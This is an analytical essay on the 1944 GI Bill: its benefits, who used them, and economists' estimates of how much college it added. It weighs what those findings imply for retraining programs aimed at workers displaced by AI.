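# What the GI Bill's measured outcomes imply for AI-driven job transition programs

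## What the GI Bill offered and who used it

The Servicemen's Readjustment Act of 1944, known as the GI Bill, was a United States law for veterans of the Second World War. The federal government paid for their schooling and job training, gave them a weekly income while they looked for work, and guaranteed loans for homes, farms and businesses. About 16 million people had served in the war, and most of them used at least one part of the program. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now often propose the GI Bill as a model for helping workers whose jobs AI takes over. Whether it can guide such programs depends partly on what it provided and which parts veterans used.

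### Why Congress passed it

Congress acted out of fear of a jobs crisis. The Department of Labor estimated during the war that 15 million service members would be unemployed once the war ended, according to the National Archives' *Servicemen's Readjustment Act (1944)*. The National Resources Planning Board, a White House agency, had begun studying the problem in 1942, and in June 1943 it recommended education and training programs. The American Legion, an organization of First World War veterans, then designed the main features of the GI Bill and pushed it through Congress.

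Legislators also remembered how the government had treated veterans of the previous war. It had sent them home with 60 dollars and a train ticket, according to Althoff and Szerman's *Race-Blind Policy and Racial Inequality* (2026). In 1924 Congress voted them a bonus that they could not cash until 1945, and when 20,000 of them marched on Washington in 1932 to demand early payment, troops drove them out with tear gas and bayonets. The Senate Finance Committee argued in its 1944 report, *Providing Federal Government Aid for the Readjustment in Civilian Life*, that the new bill's benefits would make another bonus unnecessary and cost less than one. If the country failed to reabsorb its troops, the senators wrote, "disaster and chaos are inevitable." Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on June 22, 1944.

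The GI Bill's aim was modest compared with its later reputation. Collins and Zimran (2024), in *World War II Service and the GI Bill*, stress that Congress meant to compensate veterans for interrupted educations and careers and ease them back into civilian work, not to lift them far above where they would otherwise have ended up. Many veterans could return to their earlier work or studies, but a worker whose occupation has disappeared needs a different one, which is harder to provide.

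### What the law provided

To be eligible, a veteran needed a discharge that was not dishonorable and 90 days of active service between September 16, 1940 and the end of the war, which Congress later set as July 25, 1947. Veterans discharged for an injury in the line of duty did not need the 90 days. For education benefits, Congress at first also required that the war had interrupted the veteran's schooling. According to *GI Bill*, from the reference publisher Milestone Documents, the law presumed this of anyone who had entered service at 25 or younger, and amendments of December 1945 dropped the condition. There was no test of income or ability, though a college still had to admit the applicant.

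The GI Bill, as amended up to the summer of 1948, gave each eligible veteran one year of education or training, plus a month for every month on active duty, up to four years (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Servicemen's Readjustment Act of 1944*, 1948). Eighteen months of service earned 30 months of schooling, and three years earned the maximum. The Veterans Administration (VA) paid the school directly for tuition, fees and books, up to 500 dollars for an ordinary school year. If a school charged more, the veteran could have the VA pay the excess by using up entitlement faster. At 600 dollars a year, the extra 100 used up a further fifth of a school year's entitlement. This was seldom necessary. Bound and Turner (1999) point out in *Going to War and Going to College* that 500 dollars covered the charges at Harvard.

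The GI Bill also paid veterans in school or training a monthly subsistence allowance. It started in 1944 at 50 dollars for a single veteran and 75 for one with dependents, and Congress raised these rates to 65 and 90 dollars at the end of 1945. From April 1948 a full-time student received 75 dollars if single, 105 with one dependent and 120 with more. Using median incomes in 1947, Bound and Turner estimate that the allowance replaced about half of the wages a single man gave up by studying, and about 70 percent for a married man. So even with free tuition, a single veteran at college had to make up the other half from savings, family or part-time work. A married man's allowance had to support at least two people.

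Veterans could also use the same tuition payments and allowances for vocational training, meaning classroom courses below college level at trade, technical, business or secretarial schools. States decided which schools qualified, because the law barred federal agencies from supervising schools.

On-the-job training tied public money to a particular job more closely than anything else in the Act. The veteran had to find an employer willing to train him, and the employer had to get approval from a state agency. The employer paid a trainee's wage and the VA added a subsistence allowance, subject to a ceiling on the two together. In 1948 that ceiling was 210 dollars a month for a single veteran, so a trainee earning 160 could draw at most 50. The VA paid the employer nothing. From August 1946 employers also had to file a plan listing the tasks to learn, the time for each and the wage at every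 stage. The state agency could approve the plan only if there was "reasonable certainty" that the job would exist at the end, if the job normally took between three months and two years to learn, and if veterans earned no less than other learners. It could not approve training for a job the veteran already knew how to do. A farm version, which Congress defined in 1947, combined at least 200 hours of classes a year with supervised farm work.

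Veterans without work could claim the readjustment allowance, an unemployment payment of 20 dollars a week for up to 52 weeks. The first 90 days of service gave a veteran 24 weeks of payments and each later month added four more, so about ten months of service qualified a veteran for the full 52 weeks. Claimants had to register with a public employment office, and they lost the payment for up to five weeks if they refused suitable work or skipped an available free training course without good cause. They could not receive the payment and a subsistence allowance at the same time. Self-employed veterans could also claim the readjustment allowance, and the VA made up the difference if their business cleared less than 100 dollars in a month.

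The government guaranteed private loans for homes, farms and businesses. The Senate committee's version of the bill had offered direct government loans of up to 1,000 dollars, but the final Act guaranteed half of a private loan, up to 2,000 dollars. Congress doubled that limit for real estate in 1945. Interest could not exceed 4 percent, though the VA could raise the cap slightly.

The last part was help finding work. Each state's employment service received a veterans' representative, himself a veteran, to register job seekers, track openings and persuade employers to hire. In *Will There Be Work for All?* (1944), a pamphlet for soldiers, the American Historical Association explained that the local employment office would both look for jobs and handle unemployment claims, so anyone who filed a claim could also be referred to work. The law allowed the VA to arrange educational and vocational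 guidance but did not require it to.

### Who used it

Take-up, the share of eligible people who use a benefit, varied widely across the Act's programs. Collins and Zimran reproduce figures from the President's Commission on Veterans' Pensions, a panel that reviewed veterans' benefits in 1955 and 1956. By 1955, 58 percent of World War II veterans had drawn the readjustment allowance, an unemployment payment, about 51 percent had used education or training, and 28 percent had taken a guaranteed loan. Many used more than one benefit. Veterans usually didn't draw the allowance for long. According to Milestone Documents, spending on it was a fifth of the expected cost, and unemployment was far lower than officials had feared.

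Use of education and training benefits by 1955 fell with age at discharge, from 60 percent of veterans under 25 to 34 percent of those aged 30 to 34 and 25 percent of those 35 and over. Bound and Turner suggest that older veterans enrolled less because the war had less often interrupted their schooling, many had jobs to go back to, and enthusiasm for study may fade with age. Workers who lose a job to AI in mid-career will be close in age to these older veterans, but they won't have a job waiting. A plan that assumes half of them will enroll, because half of veterans did, relies on an average raised by the youngest men.

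The education and training benefits reached 7.8 million veterans. Of these, 2.2 million went to college, roughly one in seven of all who served, and 5.6 million used the benefits for other education or training. Most users therefore did not attend college, although the GI Bill is popularly seen as a college program. *Blindly Discriminating* (Althoff and Szerman, 2026) gives the split by enrollment and by spending. The last column below shows spending per user, rounded to the nearest 50 dollars. It is calculated by dividing the 14.5 billion dollars that the National Archives reports for education and training among the 7.8 million users in those proportions.

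| Type of education or training | Share of users | Share of education spending | Spending per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | 29% | 38% | $2,450 |
| Vocational training | 44% | 38% | $1,600 |
| On-the-job and on-farm training | 27% | 24% | $1,650 |

A college student cost about 50 percent more than a trainee in either of the other two categories. Part of that gap will reflect longer courses, so it is a poor guide to cost per year. The National Archives page gives a different breakdown: 2.3 million in college, 3.5 million in school training and 3.4 million in on-the-job training. These add up to 9.2 million, well above the eight million users reported on the same page. Some veterans used more than one type, but the on-the-job figure is probably an error because it is so far above the 2.1 million implied by the enrollment shares.

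In their presentation, Althoff and Szerman attribute 58 percent of GI Bill spending between 1945 and 1955 to education and training, 32 percent to unemployment and other cash payments, and 5 percent to housing. Housing took a small share because a loan guarantee costs the government little unless the borrower stops paying.

Sources disagree on how many veterans took home loans. The National Archives counts 4.3 million loans by 1955, with a face value of 33 billion dollars, while Althoff and Szerman report that more than 6.3 million veterans used the program. The lower count fits the commission's figures for 1944 to 1955, since 28 percent of 16 million people is about 4.5 million. The higher count may well run to a later date, because lenders went on making guaranteed loans after 1955.

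The count of women is less reliable. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center reports that 332,178 women trained under the Act, but Collins and Zimran estimate that only about 350,000 women served in the wartime military. Together, these figures would mean that 95 percent of the women enrolled, almost twice the rate for veterans as a whole. That rate is hard to believe, and the Visitor Center's figure may be a count of women who were eligible.

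### Why veterans' success is hard to credit to the law

In *President's Commission on Veterans' Pensions*, March (1956), the commission's technical adviser, wrote that after the war veterans had higher incomes, better jobs and more education than nonveterans of the same age. He credited this in part to more than $24 billion in readjustment benefits. The comparison is accurate, but it is a misleading measure of what the benefits achieved.

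Selection makes the GI Bill's effect on education hard to measure, because the people who served already differed from those who did not. Suppose that 100 young men report to a draft board in 1943, and the army takes 80 and rejects 20 for poor health or weak reading. Suppose also that, with no war and no GI Bill, 16 of the 80 (20 percent) and one of the 20 (5 percent) would have finished college. Ten years later, a researcher who compares veterans with nonveterans will find a gap of 15 percentage points in college completion, even if the GI Bill sent nobody to college.

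Draft boards turned men away for illness, disability and, for part of the war, illiteracy. Collins and Zimran linked 1.7 million men's records in the 1940 census to their records in 1950, and found that future veterans already had more schooling in 1940 than other men of the same age and ethnic or racial group. But future veterans, or the fathers of the youngest, were doing no better in the labor market than others before the war, and in some respects worse. Simply comparing veterans with nonveterans therefore overstates the GI Bill's effect on education, and could overstate or understate its effect on earnings.

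Veterans also selected themselves by deciding whether to enroll. Those who enrolled were younger, and some had been headed for college before the war delayed them. The 2.2 million who attended is therefore an upper limit on the number who went because of the law, and the true number could be much smaller.

Even a study that dealt with selection perfectly would have difficulty separating the effects of the GI Bill from those of military service, because every recipient had served. Service taught some men useful skills and deprived others of years of civilian experience. Most studies can measure only the net effect of service and benefits. If lost experience lowered a man's pay by $200 a year and his GI Bill training raised it by $300, the researcher would see only a gain of $100. Workers displaced by AI would receive the benefits without having served, but they would have lost their jobs.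 A net effect measured on veterans could therefore understate or overstate what the same tuition and allowances would do for these workers.

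## The main views of what the GI Bill shows for workers displaced by AI

It is hard to separate the GI Bill's effects from those of military service and selection, so people draw very different lessons from it. Some would copy the law for workers displaced by AI. Others think that the postwar economy caused most of veterans' gains, that the benefits widened racial gaps, or that Congress only meant to compensate veterans for the years they lost to service. Critics of government retraining expect little from any new program. The law's admirers have applied it to AI directly, but most of the others wrote about the 1940s, so any lessons for AI are inferred from their work.

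### The GI Bill as a model

President Clinton said in 1995 that the GI Bill helped unleash "a prosperity never before known," and the political scientist Theda Skocpol ranked it among the best-loved and most successful social programs in American history, as Collins and Zimran note. Some supporters wanted to extend it to civilians from the start, but conservatives kept the benefits for veterans only. According to an essay on the History News Network, Samuel Rosenman, an adviser to Roosevelt, was sure that the president saw the education benefits as an "entering wedge" for federal funding of education generally.

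In 2023, Axios reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was working on a bill modeled on the GI Bill. It would train at least one million people for work with AI, particularly through paid apprenticeships. American colleges were then awarding between 130,000 and 185,000 two-year and four-year degrees a year in computing and related fields, so her goal equaled five to eight years of graduates. She compared the arrival of AI to the end of World War II, when policymakers feared a depression unless Congress acted. Her plan centered on building a workforce with AI skills, so it would help a displaced bookkeeper only if the bookkeeper could learn those skills and then find an employer who wanted them.

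Linda Stamato, a policy fellow at Rutgers University, makes the fullest case for the GI Bill as a model. Her *Preparing for a New Age* (2025) begins with the factory towns that lost their industries around the turn of the century. No new industry replaced them for a generation or more, and the towns suffered unemployment, addiction and early deaths. She fears that AI will do the same to office workers and thinks the government should act before it happens. The GI Bill appeals to her because Congress passed it before a crisis, it covered every veteran, whatever their class or race, and it kept millions of them from looking for work all at once while it paid for their training. She calls it a "model framework" for federal legislation and wants AI companies to help pay for a new version through higher taxes.

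Most of Stamato's evidence is about how many veterans used the benefits and how well the country did afterward, which can't show how veterans would have fared without the law.

Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, uses the GI Bill as proof that government can act on a large scale, but unlike Stamato, she does not propose borrowing its design. In *America Cannot Withstand the Economic Shock That's Coming*, Raimondo (2026) concedes that earlier workforce programs mostly underperformed. Her father found no effective program to help him when he lost his job at a Rhode Island watch factory at 56. But she argues that countries make real changes in times of crisis, and cites the GI Bill as one example. She thinks a mid-career accountant who loses her job to AI would gain more from a four-month credential and temporary wage insurance than from another degree. Wage insurance would make up part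 of the difference if her next job paid less.

### The postwar boom as the real cause

Several economists and historians deny that the GI Bill prevented the jobs crisis that Congress feared. In 1943 the economist Paul Samuelson warned that a hasty return to peacetime would bring the worst unemployment any economy had ever faced. Henderson points out in *The U.S. Postwar Miracle* (2010) that the government did demobilize hastily, and federal spending fell by 75 percent between 1944 and 1948, yet unemployment in those years peaked at 3.9 percent.

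The GI Bill looks too small to explain why the US avoided a depression after the war. Bohanon (2012), in *Economic Recovery*, gives it "a very minor role" because even in the fall of 1946 it had put only about 8 percent of former servicemen in college. The historian John Moser (2026), in *The Mystery of the Missing Depression*, counts about 800,000 veterans in college that September. If all of them had looked for work and found none, unemployment would have been 1.4 percentage points higher, at a little over 5 percent, which is still far from a depression.

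These writers credit private business instead. During the war the government set prices, rationed goods and banned the production of cars and refrigerators. It dropped most of these controls by the end of 1946, and factories went back to making things families wanted to buy. Moser reports that private investment rose from 7.4 billion dollars in 1943 to 33 billion in 1946, and that executives expected good times even before the war ended. In their view, veterans did well because employers were short of workers. The same argument about AI would be that training cannot do much for people if employers aren't hiring.

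However, the argument has a gap. By Henderson's figures, the armed forces shrank by 9.3 million people between August 1945 and July 1946, while civilian employment grew by 4.2 million and unemployment by 1.5 million. That leaves 3.6 million fewer people working or looking for work. Some were women who had left wartime jobs, but many were veterans. *Why Didn't the U.S. Unemployment Rate Rise at the End of WWII?* (Fujita, Ramey and Roded, 2024) finds that school and long breaks after discharge account for the whole fall in the share of men in the labor force. The GI Bill paid for much of that schooling, and its readjustment allowance made a break easier to afford. Contrary to Henderson's claim that few veterans used the allowance, more than half drew it at some point.

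Fujita and her colleagues agree with Henderson and Bohanon that a private boom created the jobs, but they explain the boom differently. Henderson and Bohanon credit the end of government controls, which a future government could imitate by deregulating. Fujita and her colleagues argue that military spending had crowded out investment in houses, machines and durable goods for years, leaving a backlog to make up once the war ended. If they are right, the boom depended on a shortage that AI would not create.

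They also followed workers month by month through the 1940s. Veterans soon returned to the kind of occupation they had held before the war and then moved up. Civilians who were laid off when the war ended took a clear step down, despite the same booming economy. Workers who lose their jobs to AI resemble those laid-off civilians more closely than they resemble the veterans.

Bohanon accepts that the GI Bill "surely" raised workers' education in the 1950s. One can therefore believe both that the boom prevented mass unemployment and that the GI Bill left veterans better educated. Bohanon and Stamato disagree mainly about whether the boom or the GI Bill made veterans prosperous.

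Sperling (2026) argues for a similar priority in *On AI*, though he is writing about present policy rather than the 1940s. He says that full employment should be the goal if AI causes major job losses. He criticizes plans for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because their supporters offered them as a way of living with permanently higher unemployment.

### Equal benefits through unequal institutions

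Stamato praises the GI Bill for including all veterans regardless of race, and its wording did. But the political scientist Ira Katznelson argued in 2005 that perhaps nothing did more than the GI Bill to widen "an already huge racial gap" after the war. The historian Kathleen Frydl found nothing discriminatory in the wording, but concluded in 2009 that Black veterans had a different GI Bill because of how officials carried it out. She called this "a feature of its implementation—and an intended one."

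Althoff and Szerman describe how Black veterans could gain less from the GI Bill than white veterans who had served the same number of months and had the same entitlement on paper. Segregationist politicians had secured the law's ban on federal supervision of schools, which left state committees to choose the schools and local VA counselors to advise applicants. Counselors steered many Black veterans away from college and into vocational courses, some of them fraudulent. Many colleges refused Black students, and many employers would not hire Black graduates on equal terms. Althoff and Szerman estimate that the law roughly doubled college completion among white men who could use it and gave Black men no comparable gain.

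Althoff and Szerman find that the gap barely shrinks when they compare Black veterans with white veterans of similar prewar schooling, income and location. This is their reply to the objection that a gap might have appeared even with fair officials, because Black veterans started with less schooling and had fewer colleges open to them. Collins and Zimran read the evidence differently. In their linked census records, Black veterans gained more schooling by 1950, relative to similar nonveterans, than white veterans did, though they were also less likely to have a job. Both studies have to infer the law's effects by comparing men who served with men who did not.

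Althoff and Szerman's argument applies to any program that gives everyone the same benefit and lets local institutions deliver it, though they do not discuss AI. Suppose two laid-off clerks each receive a $10,000 training grant. One lives near a good public college, where an adviser helps her into an accounting program. The other lives in a county where the only approved provider is a weak business school. The first clerk, who already had better options, gets more out of the grant. Much of the current effort to help workers displaced by AI would also run through local institutions. For example, RAISE US, a group that Raimondo helped found, works through states and employers, as Boak reported in *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (2026).

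### Compensation for lost years

Collins and Zimran question the standard by which admirers judge the GI Bill. If Congress meant to make up for interrupted careers, the law succeeded when veterans ended up about where they would have been without the war. The results for older veterans roughly fit this description, since by 1950 these men were doing no better in employment or income than nonveterans who had resembled them in 1940. Collins and Zimran suggest that the benefits roughly offset the lost years of civilian experience. Younger veterans came out slightly ahead. Veterans were less likely to be self-employed, perhaps because they had missed years of earning and saving.

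This reading needs some caution because Collins and Zimran avoid strong causal claims. Also, many of the veterans who went to college had only just graduated or were still studying at the time of the 1950 census, so gains from a degree could have come later.

The choice of standard also matters for AI programs. Suppose a bookkeeper earning $60,000 loses her job to AI and could find other work at $45,000, but a training program gets her a job at $50,000. An economist would count the $5,000 a year she gained as a success. But she still earns $10,000 less than she used to, so if the program promised to make up her loss, it has failed. People who hold up the GI Bill as a model often expect more than either standard requires, because they remember it as the law that lifted veterans into the middle class.

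### Doubts about government retraining

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, former senator Phil Gramm and Michael Solon, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group, argue that government should not try to cushion the transition at all. They see a consensus forming for large new training programs, unemployment aid and even a guaranteed income, and object that similar efforts in the past did little for the people in transition and raised costs for everyone else.

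Solon and Gramm start from what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction. New technology makes some jobs and investments unprofitable, and society gains more the faster those workers and that money move to something more valuable. Programs that pay people while they are out of work can slow this movement, and Solon and Gramm warn that such programs could idle millions. Their opening argument is about transition programs in general, not the GI Bill in particular, so it would be wrong to count them among the law's critics.

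Some supporters of training accept part of the criticism. Raimondo describes a landscape "littered with underperforming, small-scale training initiatives." An IBM executive who wants more federal money for short courses told Axios that training funds don't always produce skills that employers need, and that nobody knows where some of the money goes. These supporters conclude that the programs were too small or badly designed, while Solon and Gramm conclude that government is bad at this kind of work.

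The GI Bill gives some support to both sides of the argument over whether benefits encourage idleness. Moser reports that in January 1946 nearly 20 percent of veterans said they were "taking vacations" before going back to work, and he thinks the readjustment allowance encouraged the delay. Most of those who drew the allowance soon stopped, but jobs were plentiful, and it is unclear whether people would leave a similar benefit as quickly in a weak labor market.

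### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much the country owes people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Much of it depends on five factual questions.

1. Did the GI Bill add schooling, or did it mostly pay for schooling that veterans would have gotten anyway? Robert Serow, a professor of education, holds that it sped up a rise in college attendance that had already begun, according to History News Network's *The New GI bill is drawing attention to the 1944 law*. The more it paid for schooling that would have happened regardless, the less a new program could expect from free tuition.
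2. Did veterans' starting conditions or local administration cause the unequal results? Closer federal supervision could fix bad administration. It would do much less for people who lack the schooling to enter a good course or have no good college nearby.
3. Did earnings rise without a boom? Veterans of later wars came home to different economies with similar benefits, so their pay offers a way to check whether the GI Bill worked only because employers were short of workers.
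4. Do mid-career workers gain as much as young veterans did? A 23-year-old who retrains has about 40 years in which to earn back the cost, and a 53-year-old has perhaps 12. The older worker also gives up a higher wage while studying, if any job at that wage is still open to her.
5. Will there be jobs to train for? In 1946 a state official could be fairly sure that a town would still need electricians in two years. An official who approves a course in data analysis today has to guess whether AI will be doing that work by the time the students finish.

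## How much college the GI Bill added, and for whom

American colleges had 1.3 million students in 1939 and more than 2 million in 1946, and veterans made up about 70 percent of the men on campus in the first years after the war. These figures, from Bound and Turner, don't measure how many veterans went to college because of the GI Bill. To measure what the law added, economists have to estimate how many of the same men would have gone, and finished, without it.

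Researchers can best estimate the GI Bill's effect by comparing men born in different years. By the last years of the war, the military took most healthy men as they turned 18, and it needed far fewer after Japan surrendered in August 1945. A man born in 1926 was therefore much more likely to serve than a man born in 1928, for reasons neither man controlled.

### Comparing birth cohorts

Bound and Turner first compared white men born from 1923 to 1928. By 1970, 19 percent of those who had served in World War II had finished college, against 11 percent of those who had never served. Selection inflates this gap of 8 percentage points. Among high school graduates, the gap shrinks to 6 points, which is equivalent to 4 points across all veterans because about two-thirds of them had finished high school.

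For their main estimate they compared whole birth cohorts instead of individual men. The method has four steps.

1. Sort white men in the 1970 census into 24 groups by quarter of birth, from the start of 1923 to the end of 1928.
2. Work out what share of each group served in World War II and what share finished college. More than 75 percent served in every group born between 1920 and mid-1926, and the share fell steeply after that.
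3. Fit a trend line, because college completion was rising from one year's births to the next anyway.
4. Check whether the groups that served most also finished college more often than the trend predicts.

Each group's average includes the men the army rejected, so the army's choice of recruits no longer distorts the comparison. Suppose 75 percent of one group served and 25 percent of another, and the first group's college completion rate is 2 points higher than the trend alone would explain. For every 100 men, 50 more served and two more graduated, so service and benefits together raised a veteran's chance of finishing college by 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points.

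Bound and Turner's actual estimate was also about 4 points, but they treat it as a minimum. Many men born too late for World War II served in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, whose veterans had their own GI Bill. If that bill sent some of them to college, it raised the comparison group's education and made the estimate too low. In a 1979 survey, 3.6 percent of Korean War veterans born between 1923 and 1928 had earned a degree after leaving the service. Allowing for these men raises the World War II estimate to about 6 points. Bound and Turner prefer a range of 5 to 6 points and treat the raw gap of 8 points as the upper limit.

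### The cutoff at mid-1927

Althoff and Szerman use the same drop in service but focus on the birth-date cutoff where it happens. Only men born before the third quarter of 1927 had turned 18 by the time the war ended. The study uses about 1.2 million white men from the 1970 and 1980 censuses who were born within four years of the cutoff, excluding those born within three quarters of it. Althoff and Szerman fitted a line to the data on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The method works only if the two groups were otherwise alike, and in the 1940 census their families looked nearly identical in parents' schooling, fathers' wages and home ownership.

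Men on the early side of the birth-date cutoff were 16.7 percentage points more likely to have served and 1.58 points more likely to hold a four-year degree. The degree gap is small because date of birth made no difference to whether most of these men served. Of every 1,000 men on the early side, about 167 served who would not have done so if they had been born a little later. The early side also had about 16 extra graduates per 1,000 men. If all of those graduates were among the 167 extra veterans, service and benefits raised those veterans' chance of a degree by about 9.5 points (1.58 ÷ 16.7). This per-veteran estimate has a margin of error from about 7 to 12 points.

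Althoff and Szerman describe this as a doubling because 9.45 percent of the men born too late had a four-year degree, but that figure leaves out the 10.6 percent who went on to postgraduate study. If we count everyone who finished college, as Bound and Turner do, the base is 20 percent and the gain is about 10.5 points. College completion therefore rose by about half, which is still a very large effect.

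### Why the estimates differ

Stanley (2003), in *College Education and the Midcentury GI Bills*, took a third approach, comparing veterans who entered service early enough to earn Korean War benefits with those who entered after the 1955 cutoff. He used the results, along with comparisons of older and younger veterans, to set limits on the effect of the 1944 law. Collins and Zimran report his range for World War II veterans born in the mid-1920s as 4 to 7 points, while Althoff and Szerman report it as 7 to 8. The lower range is probably safer because Collins and Zimran cite the exact table it comes from.

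Collins and Zimran themselves compared veterans with nonveterans who had similar schooling, families and home counties in 1940.

| Study | Who is compared | Gain in college completion |
|---|---|---|
| Bound and Turner | Birth cohorts with high and low service | 5 to 6 points (limits 4 and 8) |
| Stanley | Veterans with and without benefits, older and younger veterans | 4 to 7 points |
| Althoff and Szerman | Men born either side of mid-1927 | 9.5 points |
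| Collins and Zimran | Veterans and similar nonveterans, in 1950 | Under 1 point for most white men |

The last estimate is low mainly because many veterans were still studying at the time of the April 1950 census. A four-year course begun in September 1946 ended in June 1950, two months after the census. Collins and Zimran found that younger white veterans were 5 to 10 points more likely than similar nonveterans to be in school at the time, and many of those students were past high school, so their result is consistent with the gains that appeared later. Its advantage is that the data predate the Korean War, so almost none of the comparison group had received benefits.

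The gap between 5 or 6 points and 9.5 is harder to explain. Althoff and Szerman attribute their higher figure to leaving out men born close to the cutoff, whose birthdays less clearly determined whether they served. Their treatment of Korea probably matters at least as much. They count service in either war as service, and so assume that both wars, and both GI Bills, raised college completion equally. Of the men born after the cutoff, 61 percent had served, mostly around the time of Korea.

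If Korean War service instead raised these men's completion by only the 3.6 points in the 1979 survey, it would have lifted the late group as a whole by 0.61 × 3.6, or about 2.2 points. The early group finished 1.6 points higher than the late group, so World War II service must have lifted it by about 3.8 points. About 77 percent of the early group served, so the effect per veteran was 3.8 ÷ 0.77, or roughly 5 points. If the Korean effect was 6 points, the effect per World War II veteran was nearly 7. The two studies therefore differ less over the data than over how much service raised Korean War veterans' completion, and a range of 5 to 7 points for World War II veterans fits most of the evidence.

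Canada provides a check, because it gave its veterans similar benefits and played only a small part in Korea. The economists Thomas Lemieux and David Card compared English-speaking Canada with Quebec, where fewer men had served. Bound and Turner report the Canadian estimate as 0.27 to 0.46 extra years of education after high school per veteran, compared with 0.23 to 0.28 years in their own preferred estimate for the United States.

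An effect of this size is about what to expect from a price cut as deep as the GI Bill's. Bound and Turner calculate that the benefits reduced the full cost of a public college, including lost wages, by 64 percent for a single man and 87 percent for a married man. Veterans responded about as strongly as students in later decades did to changes in tuition, with college-going rising roughly half a percent for each one percent cut in cost. A new program might produce a similar response only if it also replaced a large part of students' wages, because free tuition alone would leave most of the cost in place.

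These estimates describe the effect on one man, with everyone else's circumstances unchanged. If veterans filled places that other students would have taken, the country gained fewer graduates than the estimates suggest. College completion rose fairly smoothly between the 1912 and 1942 birth cohorts, with no obvious jump for the veterans' generation. Bound and Turner conclude that the war was "less of a watershed than it is sometimes depicted."

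### Whether the law or the war raised college completion

Both birth-date designs measure the combined effect of service and benefits. Service alone could have changed men's college plans, by making them more ambitious or leaving them without a job when they came home. To separate the two effects, Althoff and Szerman repeated their comparison for other wars. First World War veterans received no education benefits, and the cutoff for their draft, around the 1897 birth year, shows no clear effect on college completion. Korean War veterans had a GI Bill, and the cutoff for their draft, around the 1934 birth year, shows an effect about as large as World War II's.

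Both comparisons have weaknesses. Fewer than 5 percent of American adults had four years of college before World War II, so any effect of First World War service on college completion would have been small and easy to miss. The Korean War draft let college students defer service, and some men enrolled to avoid it. These men would have raised college completion on the draft-eligible side of the cutoff without using a GI Bill. Althoff and Szerman subtract the change among women born at the same time, which removes influences common to both sexes but not the effect of the draft, which women did not face.

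Stanley's Korean War comparison is more convincing on this point, because all the men in it had served and only some had benefits. In an early version of the study, which Bound and Turner cite, he found that the benefits added about a quarter of a year of college and raised the college completion rate by 5 percentage points. Those figures are close to the net effects for World War II, which suggests that the benefits accounted for most of the World War II effect. The Korean War GI Bill was less generous in one respect, because students had to pay tuition out of their monthly allowance, though the allowance was larger.

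### The rise in men without a high school diploma

Althoff and Szerman's per-veteran estimates for white men, sorted by highest level of schooling completed, show more college graduates and more men who never finished high school at the same cutoff.

| Highest level completed | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Less than high school | +15.4 |
| High school | −22.7 |
| Some college | −3.3 |
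| Four-year degree | +9.5 |
| Postgraduate study | +1.1 |

Average schooling rose by only 0.37 years, because losses below the college level offset much of the gain in college. The design also implies that the GI Bill drove men out of high school, so a critic could reasonably doubt its result for college.

Althoff and Szerman attribute the rise in white men without a high school diploma to war jobs. Boys who turned 16 or 17 during the war could earn good money in factories, and the older boys in the comparison faced that temptation for longer. In the states with the most war production, the share without a diploma jumps by 2.9 points at the cutoff, against 1.4 points in the states with the least. The jump in four-year degrees is nearly the same in both, at 1.7 and 1.4 points. If war jobs had caused the rise in degrees, that rise should also have been clearly larger in the states with the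 most war production.

The difference between 2.9 and 1.4 is within the margin of error, so this test only weakly supports the explanation. The draft may also have taken some boys out of school before they could graduate. Other evidence makes it unlikely that the benefits caused the damage. Collins and Zimran compared veterans with nonveterans born in the same year, who had faced the same job market in their teens, and found that the veterans had completed more schooling, even among the sons of poorly educated fathers.

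If war jobs are the cause, the 15-point figure is not an effect of service, and dividing it by the jump in service gives a meaningless number. The college estimate is then probably a little low, since some boys who left for the factories might otherwise have gone to college. The episode also suggests that high wages in a strong job market can draw young people out of school, so a program that retrains people during a boom would compete with employers for them.

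### Which veterans gained

The birth-date designs measure effects on the youngest veterans, but most veterans were born before 1922, and the median age at discharge was 27.6. The 1979 survey shows that older veterans also used the benefits for college much less. The table below gives Bound and Turner's figures for white veterans born in five different years. Each figure is based on only 140 to 330 men, so small differences between years are unreliable.

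| Year of birth | Average age at discharge | Used education benefits | Earned a degree on benefits | College years on benefits, per 100 veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 31 | 27% | 1% | 1 |
| 1918 | 28 | 37% | 3% | 21 |
| 1921 | 26 | 40% | 6% | 32 |
| 1924 | 24 | 48% | 14% | 73 |
| 1927 | 22 | 62% | 12% | 98 |

Take-up falls with age, as it did in the commission's figures, but college attendance falls far more sharply. A number of men born in 1915 enrolled, but almost none went to college, so most of those who enrolled must have chosen vocational or on-the-job training. This matters for a program aimed at people in their forties, because the GI Bill's best-documented success is among men who were about 22.

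Collins and Zimran find the same pattern by 1950. Younger white veterans had gained about 0.4 of a grade over similar nonveterans, and older ones about 0.2. About three-quarters of the younger men had still been in school in 1940, and when Collins and Zimran exclude them, the veterans' lead in school attendance shrinks, and in some groups disappears. Young men who had left school before the war were much less likely to go back, even with the government paying, and most displaced workers also left school long ago.

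Stanley estimates that the World War II and Korean War GI Bills together raised college and other postsecondary attainment by 15 to 20 percent among all men born between 1921 and 1933. He found that the gains in college attainment from both laws were concentrated among veterans from families in the upper half by socioeconomic status.

Poorer veterans gained more at lower levels of education. Among younger white men whose fathers had less than nine years of schooling, Collins and Zimran estimate that veterans had completed 0.3 to 0.5 of a grade more than nonveterans by 1950. Some of that gain may have come from finishing high school, which many colleges let veterans do on campus. Studies that measure only degrees will miss these gains.

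The GI Bill barely changed the family backgrounds of students at the most selective colleges. In *The G.I. Bill, Standardized Testing, and Socioeconomic Origins*, Abramitzky, Kowalski and colleagues (2024) linked records of 2.5 million students at 65 elite colleges to censuses to identify their family backgrounds. Close to 70 percent of the male students born in the third quarter of 1927 had served in the war, against less than 20 percent of those born a year later. If the GI Bill had opened these colleges to poorer men, the earlier group should have come from poorer families. The study found no such difference, and its data were good enough to rule out even a modest increase in poorer students. Lower-income and middle-income men also did not become noticeably more likely to attend an elite college. At elite public colleges, the share of lower-income and middle-income men was, if anything,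 lower among the likely veterans.

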